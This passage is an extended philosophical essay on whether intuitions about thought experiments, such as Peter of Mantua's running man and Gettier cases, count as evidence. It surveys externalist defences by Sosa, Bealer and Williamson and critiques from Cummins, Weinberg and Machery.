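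In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about half of the professional philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards externalism about justification, and a little over a third accepted or leaned towards internalism. Yet, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists who have written about the new evil demon share the intuition that its victim is as justified as anyone else. Many externalists, including Goldman and Sosa, have therefore tried to accommodate that intuition.

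## The running man: how externalists explain the authority of intuitions

You see Plato running and mistake him for Socrates, so you confidently believe that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in a distant city. Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century philosopher, used this example against the theory that knowledge is confident true belief. He trusted his readers to feel that you do not know that Socrates is running. Boyd and Nagel (2013), in *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, retell the story and add that South Asian philosophers had devised similar cases as early as the eighth century. In these cases, someone infers a true conclusion from a reasonable but false belief, and the philosophers denied that such a person has knowledge.

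For a phenomenal conservative, the verdict on the running man has authority because of how the case strikes the reader. Externalists say the verdict is evidence because it comes from an ability that usually gets such things right, whether or not the reader can show this. Suppose two readers both have the impression that you do not know, one because she is good at telling who knows what, and the other because he thinks nobody ever knows anything about philosophers. If neither has any reason for doubt, a phenomenal conservative must say that both have some justification, while an externalist can say that only the reader with the ability does. The externalist's answer seems right, but externalists still have to say what the ability is, and they disagree about it.

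### Keeping track of what others know

Boyd and Nagel identify the ability with mindreading, which is also why Nagel expected people across cultures to agree about Gettier cases. People use it constantly. "Know" and "think" are the eighth and twelfth most common verbs in English, and every language in the World Loanword Database, a sample from every inhabited continent, has a word for each. Some linguists claim that both verbs translate exactly into every natural language, but that is probably too strong if Machery and colleagues are right that the Bengali *jáná* does not always distinguish knowing from believing. Psychologists have found that children in several cultures learn the word for "know" before the word for "think" and use it more.

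Nagel also cites evidence that people use the same capacity on characters in stories. Similar brain regions become active when people read about a character's knowledge and beliefs and when they play a game in which they must work out what their partner knows or believes.

A judgement can be common and still be wrong. Boyd and Nagel point out that people are unrealistically optimistic about themselves, their future and how much control they have. This illusion is useful because it fades while people are deciding what to do and returns when they have to act, which helps them act with confidence. Boyd and Nagel think that judgements about knowledge are instead under pressure to be accurate. A bird that hides food keeps more of it if it can tell which of its rivals know where the food is. Chimpanzees are good at telling who knows where food is when they are competing for it, but bad at it when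 they have to choose between human helpers, only some of whom know. People also need to know whom to believe. Dan Sperber and colleagues call our capacity to monitor the quality of what others tell us "epistemic vigilance", and even very young children use it to tell reliable informants from unreliable ones.

In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, including the experimental philosophers Buckwalter, Turri and Knobe, argued that attributing knowledge is a more basic part of mindreading than attributing belief. Nonhuman primates seem to attribute knowledge, although there is little sign that they attribute beliefs, and children attribute knowledge earlier than belief. If Phillips and colleagues are right, a reader probably does not reach her verdict on the running man by first attributing a belief to him and then checking whether it meets further conditions. That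 would support the idea that the verdict does not depend on anybody's definition of knowledge. But Stich's objection still applies to the evidence from animals, which concerns a simpler skill than the one philosophers rely on.

Attributions of knowledge could also be useful without being true. In 1971 Peter Unger compared knowledge with flatness. Almost nothing is literally flat, since even a table has microscopic bumps, but it is useful to call a table flat. Unger held that knowledge likewise requires complete certainty, so nearly all everyday claims to know are false, though they may be close enough to the truth for our purposes. If he is right, the advantages of mindreading would explain why we attribute knowledge but would not show that our attributions are correct.

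Boyd and Nagel reply that Unger relies on intuition himself. He argued that knowledge requires certainty because it feels contradictory to say, "He really knows that it is raining, but he isn't actually certain of it." He therefore trusts the impression that somebody lacks knowledge but not the impression that somebody has it, an asymmetry that Keith DeRose called awkward. This reply works well against Unger, but less well against someone who claims only that natural selection would have required only approximately accurate intuitions, which may fail in the rare cases philosophers invent.

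### Williamson on judging cases

Williamson reaches a similar conclusion without much psychology. He thinks that a reader who says you do not know that Socrates is running is applying her concept of knowledge as she does in everyday life, except that the situation is described rather than observed. She is using her ordinary ability to apply concepts, not a special faculty whose reliability she needs to check.

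He combines this with the view, defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. If the reader knows that you lack knowledge in Peter's example, that fact is part of her evidence, and she can use it against the theory that knowledge is confident true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who prefer to talk about knowledge can understand the use of intuitions as evidence in this way.

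A drawback of Williamson's view is that a reader whose verdict is false has no such evidence, even if her situation feels just like that of a reader who is right. A philosopher who thinks that Katie does not know there is a pen on her table, and a lay person who thinks that she does, may each take their own verdict as evidence. At most one of them is correct, and we can use Williamson's theory to work out which of them has the evidence only if we already know whether Katie knows. He would answer that evidence works this way everywhere, and that two witnesses who remember a car as being different colours are no better off. But other people may have seen the car, whereas everyone who judges Katie's case has the same story to go on.

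### Sosa's competence

Ernest Sosa's account of intuitions as attractions to assent covers arithmetic, logic and ethics as well as knowledge. Ichikawa (2011), in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology*, describes three reasons Sosa gives for thinking that intuition does not work like sight. Visual experience happens to a person, but an attraction to assent can be stronger or weaker than it should be. Someone who sees a table has a visual experience as well as a belief, but Sosa finds no comparable experience between understanding that 1 + 1 = 2 and being drawn to accept it. Finally, the sun can cause an experience of sunshine, but the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 causes nothing.

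Ichikawa thinks Sosa asserts the point about the missing experience without arguing for it. He finds the point about causes more convincing. He adds that a person in a dark room is under no pressure to believe the walls are red, whereas a person who understands that 2 + 2 = 4 and feels no attraction to it is reasoning badly and ought to believe it anyway. This is also a problem for phenomenal conservatism, which gives no grounds for criticizing her for not believing it.

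Sosa next considers a view he finds in Descartes, on which some propositions attract our assent simply because we understand them and they are true. This cannot be the whole account, because a false proposition can attract assent just as reasonably. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, but if that were true, a single grain would be a heap. Sosa therefore replaces truth with competence. *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout for a Harvard course, sets out his definition. A person rationally intuits that *p* if and only if:

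- considering *p* with understanding is enough to attract her to assent to it,
- she has a competence to tell true propositions from false ones, by understanding alone, within some set of similar propositions that includes *p*, and
- this competence explains the attraction.

A competence is a disposition, based in the person herself, that gives mostly accurate results in normal conditions. On this definition, a prejudiced reader who is attracted to the claim that the running man lacks knowledge is right, but he does not rationally intuit it, because a competence does not explain his attraction.

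Sosa also requires every proposition in the set to be necessarily true or necessarily false. Malmgren's reading of the verdict on Smith, that someone *could* be in his position and lack knowledge, meets this requirement. Williamson's reading, about what *would* be so if somebody were in that position, does not, because its truth depends on what the world happens to be like. According to the handout, Sosa has no deep reason for the restriction, so he could probably relax it.

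Sosa's account also has to say which mistaken intuitions justify beliefs. Suppose somebody reasons, "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. Therefore, it rained." The inference must have seemed right to him, but he is not justified in drawing the conclusion. Sosa says the mistake is his own fault because it came from haste or carelessness. The mistake about the heap comes from the way human minds work, and a person who makes it can still be justified.

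The answer about Linda the bank teller is hard to classify. Training does not seem to remove the error, which suggests that it is part of our make-up. But Sosa sometimes explains the distinction by how easily a person could have avoided the mistake, and most people avoid this kind of mistake when they count a hundred patients. He needs to choose between these explanations before he can say whether the answer about Linda can be justified.

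García-Arnaldos (2026) defends Sosa against the experimental critics by arguing that philosophers modify, refine and evaluate their intuitions as they work. People can improve a competence, but practice did not change lay people's verdicts on Peter's watch, so it is uncertain whether practice improves the competence that matters here.

### Bealer's guesser and the multigon

Sosa does not explain why understanding a proposition should make someone good at judging whether it is true. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, tries to explain this. He agrees with reliabilists that a basic source of evidence must be tied to the truth, but thinks the tie cannot be a mere law of nature.

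In his argument, Bealer imagines a creature that makes guesses. Beings on a distant planet, far more intelligent than the creature, have proved some extremely difficult mathematical truths. By a law of nature, whenever one of these truths comes up, the beings telepathically make the creature guess that it is true, and the creature never guesses that anything is true in other circumstances. It knows nothing about the beings and could never work out the mathematics. Its guesses are always right, but Bealer finds it absurd to say that merely guessing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true gives the creature evidence for it.

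Bealer concludes that the tie must hold necessarily. On his view, modal reliabilism, a source of evidence is basic if and only if, necessarily, if someone in sufficiently good cognitive conditions worked the claims from that source into a theory, the theory would be correct about whether most of them were true. This allows for mistakes, because it concerns only most of the claims. It also allows for human limitations, since we may never reach those conditions, though Bealer thinks we come close when we consider elementary questions.

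He restricts the account to basic sources, which he takes to be experience and intuition. This helps him with familiar problems for reliabilism. Someone surrounded by liars she could never detect still gets evidence from what they tell her, because testimony is reliable according to the best theory based on her own experiences and intuitions. Norman's clairvoyance gives him no evidence unless it is reliable according to such a theory.

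To explain why intuition should have a necessary tie to the truth, Bealer imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", in her journal. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with a thousand sides, but has never considered whether a triangle could be a multigon. Suppose the word expresses a definite concept, either that of a closed figure with straight sides or that of a closed figure with at least five straight sides. One day, while alert and thinking clearly, she considers triangles. It will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if her concept is the first, and that it cannot if her concept is the second. If she had neither intuition, Bealer says, we would conclude that she did not have a definite concept or was not thinking normally.

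Bealer concludes from this that, in general, fully possessing a concept is partly a matter of being able to have correct intuitions about it in good enough conditions. He adds a stability requirement to exclude correct answers that would not last. Someone settles a question in the right way only if she reaches a point where further improvement in her intelligence, attention or stock of concepts would not change her answer, as long as she still understands the question in the same way.

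Bealer (1996) calls the argument from evidence and the argument from concepts largely independent. A critic who is unconvinced by the multigon example therefore still has to answer the guesser example.

If Bealer is right, a reader's verdict on the running man shows which concept of knowledge she already had. She has applied "know" to people who can see what is happening and withheld it from people who are guessing, but she has never considered someone who is right because he mistook one runner for another. When she does, her understanding of the word gives her the answer. This explains why the verdict can surprise someone who accepts a definition it contradicts.

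*Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* argues that this theory of concepts faces serious problems, and that even if it were true, it would not follow that we can answer philosophy's central questions by reflecting on our intuitions. One reason for caution is that the theory implies that anyone who fully possesses a concept will be accurate, but it does not identify who does. When philosophers and lay people give opposite verdicts on Katie, Bealer can infer that they have different concepts, that some of them do not fully possess the concept they share, or that some are not thinking in good enough conditions. The multigon example does not help him choose between these explanations, because there he stipulates that the woman's concept is definite.

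Bealer also has to make an exception for things like water, because nobody could discover by thought alone that water is H₂O. He requires only that someone who understands "water" can answer certain questions about hypothetical cases. For example, if all the water on Earth is H₂O, she should find it intuitive that a liquid on another planet that looked just like water but had a different composition would not be water. So if knowledge is like water, intuitions can tell us what sort of thing it is but not what it consists of.

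### Knowledge or our concept of it

Goldman and Pust doubt that intuitions are direct evidence of anything outside the mind. On their view, which they call mentalism, a concept is a psychological structure in someone's head. Your concept of knowledge helps cause your verdict on the running man, which explains why the verdict is good evidence of what the concept contains. They see no comparable explanation of how a verdict could be evidence of something beyond the mind, such as an abstract form of knowledge or a natural kind. On this view, philosophers who test definitions against stories are finding out how people represent knowledge.

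Mentalism gives intuitions a secure place as evidence, but it changes the question from what knowledge is to what our concept of knowledge is. Peter of Mantua thought he had refuted his opponents' theory of knowledge itself. A mentalist can reply that whatever fits our concept of knowledge *is* knowledge, so we learn about knowledge by studying the concept. That is convincing for a word like "bachelor" but less so for "fish", since studying a concept that covered whales would not have shown that whales were fish.

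Mentalism also makes it too easy to settle disputes. If most lay people's concept of knowledge applies to Katie and most philosophers' does not, both groups can be correctly reporting their own concepts without anyone having learned whether she knows.

Goldman and Pust worry that philosophers' theories shape their verdicts, but Goldman's own change of theory offers some reassurance. He gave up his causal theory of knowledge for reliabilism partly because he had thought of examples that fitted the causal theory but did not seem to be knowledge. Boyd and Nagel also cite recent tests in which linguists' judgements about grammar appeared to be independent of their theories, contrary to the earlier finding that linguists' judgements tend to favour their theories.

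Hilary Kornblith rejects the mentalist's question. Chemists who want to understand aluminium study the metal, because studying the popular concept of it would teach them only about people. He thinks epistemologists should study knowledge in the same way, because it is a natural phenomenon. Biologists who study animal behaviour explain a species' survival by its capacity to get reliable information about its surroundings. Kornblith argues in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) that these biologists are studying knowledge, which he takes to be reliably produced true belief. In his view, intuitions help at the start, as a rock collector's eye helps him gather samples that look alike. A theory of what the samples are made of can later show that he grouped some of them wrongly, and a theory of knowledge can correct intuitions in the same way.

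The comparison explains why experts' judgements should improve with their theories, and why an intuition may turn out to be false. But it fits the running man badly. Biologists explain a species' survival by the general accuracy of its senses, and a single lucky success doesn't affect that explanation. It is hard to see how observing animals could show that you do not know that Socrates is running. Kornblith must either find a use in biology for the distinction between knowledge and lucky true belief or accept that his best theory may not include it. If he accepts that, the verdict on the running man would count as a misclassification, like a rock put in the wrong box, though most epistemologists would be reluctant to abandon it.

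There is a position between these two. Someone who looks at a bar of metal and says that it is aluminium uses her concept of aluminium, but she is talking about the metal. Williamson, Boyd and Nagel can say that a reader who judges the running man likewise uses her concept of knowledge to say something about his state of mind. She may be mistaken, and a study of her concept would help to explain how, but her judgement is not about the concept. This keeps Peter's argument as he meant it. It also means that these three, unlike Goldman and Pust, must explain why the verdicts should be accurate about knowledge itself, and mindreading is meant to provide that explanation.

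### How broad is the ability?

How reliable an ability is depends on how we describe the ability. Sosa's definition refers to a set of similar propositions, which might contain all claims about who knows what, only claims about people who are right by luck, or only claims about people who mistake one runner for another. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It also arises for the man who believes of every number that it is not prime. The Harvard handout lists it among the objections to Sosa, with "Insert failed attempt at a solution here" where his reply would go.

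Suppose a woman makes 1,000 judgements about who knows what. Of these, 990 concern colleagues and neighbours, and she gets 960 of those right. The other ten concern stories like Peter's.

| Her record on the ten stories | Accuracy in judging who knows what | Accuracy in judging such stories |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 97% | 100% |
| Half correct | 96.5% | 50% |
| None correct | 96% | 0% |

If the relevant ability is judging who knows what, and someone does this well in everyday life, her ability is highly reliable even if she is wrong about every story. A good everyday record therefore does not by itself show that philosophers should trust verdicts on stories.

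A natural reply is to individuate abilities by the psychological process involved. If the woman judges colleagues and fictional characters by the same process, her success with colleagues supports her verdicts on the characters. But a process can be reliable in general and mostly wrong about a particular kind of case. In one of Koriat's experiments, about 85% of people chose the wrong one of two line segments as the longer. Nagel points out that they used the same techniques that usually give the right answer, and that the deceptive pairs felt no different from ordinary ones. An externalist therefore needs some reason to think that the stories are not like the deceptive lines.

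### Ordinary cases and odd ones

Everyday life might provide the reason if it taught people to distinguish knowledge from lucky true belief. At first it seems unable to, because a rival who correctly believes that there is food behind a rock will go there whether or not he knows it. A person who confused the two would therefore rarely make a wrong prediction.

Williamson's example of a burglar suggests otherwise. The burglar spends all night searching a house, at great risk, because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had merely had a true belief, he might have inferred it from the false belief that there was a diamond under the bed, and then he would have given up after looking there. So knowledge is often a better guide than true belief to what someone will go on doing. The same is true of the running man. If you catch up with the runner and find that he is Plato, you will stop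 believing that Socrates is running, even though Socrates still is, whereas someone who had seen Socrates running would keep believing it.

This gives externalists a good reason to trust verdicts on people whose belief rests on a mistake they could discover. Gettier's Smith will lose confidence in his belief about the ten coins when he hears that Jones did not get the job, and Bob would be unsure what Jill drives if he learned that someone had stolen her Buick. Externalists have much less reason to trust the textbook verdicts on Katie and Darrel. If Katie goes back to the table she will find a pen, and if Darrel takes a closer look at the animal he will see a squirrel. Ordinary people are also more willing to say that Katie and Darrel know than that Smith and Bob do. That is roughly the pattern to expect if everyday experience shapes the ability, but to find out whether the difference is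 caused by what the character is likely to discover, researchers would have to vary that and keep everything else the same.

Boyd and Nagel also defend verdicts on the odder cases by pointing to simple ones, such as a justified belief that is false, on which people agree almost completely. They think this agreement makes it more plausible that disagreement about subtle cases comes from incidental features, such as a story that is hard to follow, than from different ideas of knowledge. Goldman's story of the barns, for instance, leaves open how likely Henry was to look at a fake at that moment. DeRose has observed that it is easier to deny that Henry knows if he has just mistaken a whole series of fakes for barns. Boyd and Nagel suggest retesting intuitions that divide people on clearer versions of the story. They argue that any remaining disagreement would not discredit the rest of our intuitions,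 just as we do not give up on colour vision because some people are colour-blind.

The comparison with colour-blindness would be more helpful if we knew who had the defect. But the advice to clarify the stories is sound, and it has already had some success in Turri's experiment with Indian participants.

### Reliable but groundless from the inside

Bealer's guesser raises a problem for any view that rests on reliability alone. If it guessed about who knows what, instead of about theorems, its guesses would be as accurate as anyone's intuitions could be, but it would have no more reason to rely on them than on a coin toss. Sosa can exclude the guesser because its guesses do not come from understanding. Boyd and Nagel can say that it lacks the natural ability that people have. But both replies depend on how the verdicts arise, which a person cannot tell by introspection.

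Sosa accepts that a rational intuition may feel exactly like a prejudice. He replies that perception, memory and introspection also have misleading counterparts, and that it is too much to ask for an inner mark that always distinguishes the genuine state from the misleading one. This is a fair reply to the demand for such a mark, but it does not tell someone with no sign of which state she is in whether to accept her intuitive verdicts.

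Ichikawa's examples of skill make trusting intuitions look more reasonable. Professional outfielders in baseball know at once which way to run for a ball, though few could say how they know, and expert poker players often cannot explain their judgements either. It would be foolish of them to distrust their intuitions for lack of a reason. But their long records of catching balls and winning hands give them excellent grounds for trusting their judgements in general, even though each one feels groundless. A reader of philosophical stories has such a record only for her everyday judgements about other people, so whether she can rely on it depends on whether she uses the same ability to judge the stories and whether that ability works there.

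An externalist can say that her intuitions justify her verdicts even before she settles this, just as a child can learn things by looking before he studies optics. Sosa separates whether our abilities are good from how we could find out, and only the first affects whether a verdict is justified. This reply works well for a reader who has never wondered about her intuitions, but it is weaker for one who has, because most externalists accept that a good reason for doubt can defeat a belief even if a reliable ability produced it. The surveys about Katie give a philosopher such a reason. The running man case is less worrying, because the belief in it rests on a mistake about whom the believer saw, and most lay people agree with Peter of Mantua about cases of that kind.

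## Galileo's telescope: whether intuitions can be checked or discredited

Someone who doubts her intuitions might want to test them, as people test an instrument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope was producing them. The proper response was to point it at something of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argues that nobody can test philosophical intuitions in this way, and that philosophers should therefore put no faith in them.

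Cummins thinks reflective equilibrium seems authoritative only because people recognise it as ordinary scientific method. Scientists also revise theories to fit observations and dismiss some observations as noise, but they have reason to trust the observations they keep. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is:

1. We are justified in relying on a source of evidence only if we have independent grounds for thinking that it is reliable.
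2. We have no independent grounds for thinking that intuitions are reliable.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in relying on intuitions.

To test how well Anna can tell who knows what, we would need a list of correct answers to compare with hers. Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that Cummins rules out nearly every way of getting such a list. The answers cannot come from Anna's own intuitions or from those of experts, which are also untested. Using only stories that everyone agrees about would teach us nothing, because we would know in advance that Anna agrees too. The remaining source is a complete and well-supported theory of knowledge, and anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions.

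Cummins also suspects that intuitions come from theories people hold without realising it, and that these theories are probably wrong. This would explain why philosophers so easily dismiss an opponent's intuition as the product of a bad theory, and why the opponent cannot prove otherwise.

### Testing eyes with eyes

Perception does not meet Cummins's demand either. An optician can tell whether a patient reads an eye chart correctly because he sees the letters himself. Another optician may have tested his eyes, but at some point somebody relied on eyes that nobody had tested. If the first premise were true, nobody would be justified in believing what they see. The same goes for any other source, because the demand leads to the regress that Huemer described.

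Weatherson sees a difference, however, because we can check sight against touch, while intuitions don't seem to divide into separate kinds that could check one another. Irikefe answers that this would not satisfy Cummins, since nobody has tested touch either. Irikefe is right, but Weatherson's comparison does not depend on Cummins's premise. When a cup both looks and feels round, we have some evidence that both senses are working, because they could have disagreed. We also discover errors of sight when we trip over a step we misjudged. So the first premise is false, but sight has passed many tests that it could have failed, far more than intuitions about knowledge have.

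Avner Baz, a philosopher who studies ordinary uses of language, thinks that everyday claims about knowledge face such tests but philosophers' verdicts do not. If a manager tells a client that her colleague knows about a meeting, and the colleague never turns up, the client can complain. If a philosopher gives the wrong verdict on Smith, the worst that can happen is that other philosophers disagree. Irikefe objects that having something at stake can make people's judgements worse. Two researchers showed almost 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's photograph was half-empty, but 15% of his voters chose it, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. A wrong answer had no consequences for these voters, though. They would probably have looked harder if they had been responsible for supplying each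 crowd with water, which is the kind of consequence Baz has in mind.

### Partial tests

Galileo's test was less thorough than Cummins suggests. Machery points out that people could check the telescope's view of a tower on earth against the tower itself, but could not do the same for craters on the moon, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation. Anyone who believed in mountains on the moon had to assume that the telescope worked the same way on distant things as on near ones.

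Jonathan Weinberg and four colleagues think that intuitions could in principle pass a similar test. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), they argue that to check a source we need to know the right answers to only some questions, and to understand how the source works well enough to judge whether its success should extend to the rest.

In a few areas we can check an intuition against answers that don't come from it. Counting a hundred patients shows that most people's intuition about Linda the bank teller is wrong. It also seems obvious that through a point outside a straight line there is exactly one line parallel to it. According to general relativity this fails near massive bodies such as the sun, although across a room the error is too small to measure. A philosopher could reply that the intuition was only about Euclid's idealised space, and is true of that. Intuitions about which sets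 exist are right about the set of even numbers but wrong about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. These intuitions are mostly right about familiar things and go wrong about unfamiliar ones, though Linda shows that intuitions can also fail in familiar cases.

Such answers are harder to find about knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody uses their senses to find out whether an imaginary man knows something. But people do predict what real colleagues will do from what they think those colleagues know, and some of these predictions fail, so everyday verdicts get a partial test. Weinberg and his colleagues accept that everyday intuitions might supply the right answers, but deny that anyone has an account of these intuitions that would also justify trusting philosophers' verdicts on strange cases. For expert intuitions and especially clear intuitions,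 there are accounts of why they should be good that would cover philosophers' cases, but nobody has shown independently that they are good. Weinberg and his colleagues conclude that no good test is available yet, though one may be possible.

Irikefe thinks Williamson and Nagel have already supplied the missing account with their view that people judge stories using the abilities they use on real people. He would extend our trust only to stories with "mundane realism", whose events could easily happen given how the world is now. Improbable events can meet this standard. Someone could easily win a lottery, for example, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. A hospital admitting a second Mary Jones would also qualify, but a person splitting into two people would not.

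This rule excludes the most fantastic stories, but it does not separate good verdicts from bad ones very well. A burglar could easily leave a pen like Katie's on her table, and prairie dogs could easily move into Darrel's park, yet people disagree about both cases. Irikefe accepts that mundane realism is only a rough guide and leaves the final decision to experiments. Most of the experiments, however, measure agreement, which would not have answered Horky's doubts about the telescope, because ten telescopes from the same workshop could share a defect.

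Perhaps some intuitions don't need this kind of test. It would be odd to tell someone who cannot conceive of a true contradiction that her intuition is unreliable because she has never visited a world with a different logic. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, an online essay, distinguishes intuitions that serve as predictions, which have to be reliable, from those that express an attitude towards a norm. The verdict that Emily should not deny what she sees could express such an attitude. The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge is more like a prediction if, as Boyd and Nagel think, it describes his state of mind, so it seems more reasonable to ask for a test of that verdict.

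### Accuracy and trustworthiness

Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg make a more modest complaint than Cummins's in *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions* (2014). They agree with Boyd and Nagel that intuitions are probably right more often than wrong, but deny that this is enough to make them trustworthy.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a philosopher judges ordinary cases correctly 98% of the time and unusual ones 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. If nine in ten of her judgements concern ordinary cases, her overall accuracy is:

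0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.937

Suppose a philosopher's verdicts about whether someone knows something are right 93.7% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time in unusual cases. She chooses between theories of knowledge on the basis of five verdicts, and her mistakes are independent of one another. If each verdict were 93.7% likely to be correct, the probability that all five were correct would be 0.937⁵, or about 72%. But theories of knowledge mostly agree about ordinary cases, so the five verdicts that help her choose will be about unusual ones. The probability that they are all correct is therefore 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

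Low accuracy can also make a source of evidence look less useful than it is. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that tells acids from bases and is right only 51% of the time. If its errors are random and independent across readings of the same sample, a chemist can take many readings and go with the majority. After about 7,000 readings, the majority will be right about 95% of the time.

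Weinberg's other device is right 95% of the time but always gives the same reading for the same sample, so repeating the test is pointless. A chemist who has no idea which of 15 samples are acids tests them all, and the device identifies every one as an acid. The theory that they are all acids is now far more probable than any other single theory, but its probability is only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

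Weinberg thinks philosophers are in a similar position. They have used intuitions to reduce the possible theories to a fairly small number, but they can't use them to decide between those that remain, and they have no agreed way to weigh one theory's conflicts with intuition against another's. This is a bigger problem for establishing a theory than for refuting one. An epistemologist can reject the justified-true-belief theory if she is right about a single story, but to accept a replacement she has to be right about all the stories she used to eliminate its rivals.

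### Machery's general argument

Machery thinks people mostly judge badly the cases philosophers care about. Competing theories tend to agree about everyday situations, so philosophers have to invent ones where the theories disagree, much as scientists design artificial experiments. The resulting stories have what he calls "disturbing characteristics". They are unlike anything readers normally meet, and they separate features that normally go together. In everyday life, for example, someone with a justified true belief nearly always has knowledge, but Gettier's characters have justified true beliefs without knowledge. A reader who relies on the usual signs of knowledge may therefore misjudge these stories.

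Machery turned this into an argument for widespread scepticism about philosophical cases in *Philosophy within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, reproduces its steps, which amount to this:

1. Unreliable judgements are seriously defective.
2. People's judgements about most of the philosophical cases that experimenters have examined are unreliable.
3. If so, their judgements about most philosophical cases are probably unreliable.
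4. If most judgements of some kind are probably seriously defective, we should suspend judgement on matters of that kind, except where we know that a judgement is an exception.
5. Therefore, we should suspend judgement about philosophical cases, except where we know that people judge them reliably.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions, illustrates the second step. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers have taken this as evidence that pleasure is not all that matters. But Felipe De Brigard found that many people are also unwilling to unplug when they imagine already being in the machine. Their answers seem to reflect a preference for keeping the life they have. An experimenter can therefore discredit a verdict by showing that it depends on something irrelevant, even without knowing the right verdict.

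For epistemic intuitions, the second step is much weaker than it once looked. The cultural difference in verdicts about Jill's car and the effect of reading order on verdicts about Truetemp mostly disappeared in larger or more careful studies. Irikefe adds that the story of Paul and Mary Jones has both of Machery's disturbing characteristics, yet people nearly everywhere give the same verdict on it. So those characteristics are not enough to make verdicts unstable.

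People who agree could all be mistaken, and the verdicts on Katie and Truetemp remain unsettled. Machery's argument therefore still gives a good reason to suspend judgement about those cases, but not about every epistemological thought experiment.

Bealer adds in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* that no experiment could refute the connection he sees between intuition and truth, because that connection requires cognitive conditions that humanity may approach only by working together over generations, if at all. This doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust her present verdict on Truetemp.

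### Arguments that rely on what they attack

Bealer and Joel Pust give the critics a more ambitious reply, that their own arguments depend on intuitions. Cummins's first premise is about when people are justified, which nobody could establish by observation. If we accept it, we do so because trusting an untested instrument strikes us as unreasonable, and this is an epistemic intuition. If Cummins is right, the intuition is worthless and we have no reason to accept his premise. The premise could still be true, but his argument cannot give anyone a justified belief in its conclusion.

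Dixon makes a similar charge against the first and fourth steps of Machery's argument. Most epistemologists agree that unreliable judgements are defective, but Dixon thinks they believe this because of the method Machery rejects. Machery says that it would be foolish to decide what to believe by tossing a coin, and that someone who knows that most of the eggs in a pack are rotten should throw out the whole pack. He can appeal to these examples because he doesn't question judgements about everyday cases.

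Dixon replies that other everyday examples point the other way. Ashley, a professional singer, has the rare ability to name notes by ear, though she is right only 45% of the time. In an experiment by Turri, Alvin is very unreliable at remembering directions but correctly turns right on the way to a pharmacy, and 77% of participants said he knew that he should turn right.

Neither example seriously weakens Machery's argument. Ashley's talent is impressive, but nobody should trust her to identify a note, and Machery's premise is about her judgements. The Alvin example is harder for Machery to answer, because his case against philosophers relies on what ordinary people say. But readers may have assumed that Alvin's memory was working on this occasion, even if they thought it unreliable in general.

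Dixon also argues that the first step has to cover all unreliable judgements and is therefore a claim about what must be so, which is the kind of claim Machery thinks philosophers cannot know. But a claim about all actual cases need not be a claim about all possible cases. For example, a shopkeeper can know that all the eggs in a pack are rotten without knowing anything about every possible egg.

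A critic could also use intuitions without endorsing them, as a lawyer can use a witness's own words to discredit him. The critic argues that if intuitions were good evidence, they would be evidence that unreliable sources justify nothing, and so would count against themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this critic will probably have no justified views left about what counts as evidence, including his view that experiments are good evidence.

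*How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* offers critics two safer replies, one of which is to make narrower criticisms. Because "intuition" is a label for several psychological processes, a critic can use epistemic intuitions to criticise moral ones, or intuitions about coin tosses to criticise intuitions about lucky beliefs. This works only if the processes are separate. On Williamson's view, a critic who rejected verdicts on Gettier cases would also have to reject everyday judgements about knowledge.

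The other reply avoids this problem by changing the standard. In double-blind trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. Scientists introduced these trials because they thought professional research should be more careful than everyday life, not because they thought nobody learns anything by looking. Likewise, a critic can accept that intuitions give people knowledge and still expect philosophers, whose job is inquiry, to correct for known biases or find other evidence. Weinberg similarly argues that armchair resources are too limited for philosophy's needs and that experiments are a necessary addition. This conclusion is much milder than Cummins's. It still rests on the epistemic intuition that professionals should meet a higher standard, but the argument doesn't ask anyone to give up that intuition.

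### The crystal ball

Defenders of intuition have a similar problem. The most direct reason for thinking that intuitions justify beliefs is that many beliefs, such as the belief that nothing can be red and green all over, seem justified simply because they are intuitive. But that judgment is itself an intuition. Relying on a source of belief to show that the same source can be trusted is called epistemic circularity. Phenomenal conservatism does not avoid this circularity, because philosophers defend it by appealing to intuitions about cases such as Susan's.

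If someone asks a crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable and it shows the word "yes", she has learned nothing about their reliability, because an unreliable ball could show "yes" just as easily.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if epistemic circularity were always unacceptable, nobody could defend perception or memory either, because any defence would eventually rely on them. If it is sometimes acceptable, critics have to explain why it isn't for intuition. The encyclopedia also suggests that intuition has an advantage, since only intuitions can have contents about justification, and nobody can see, for example, that seeing justifies beliefs.

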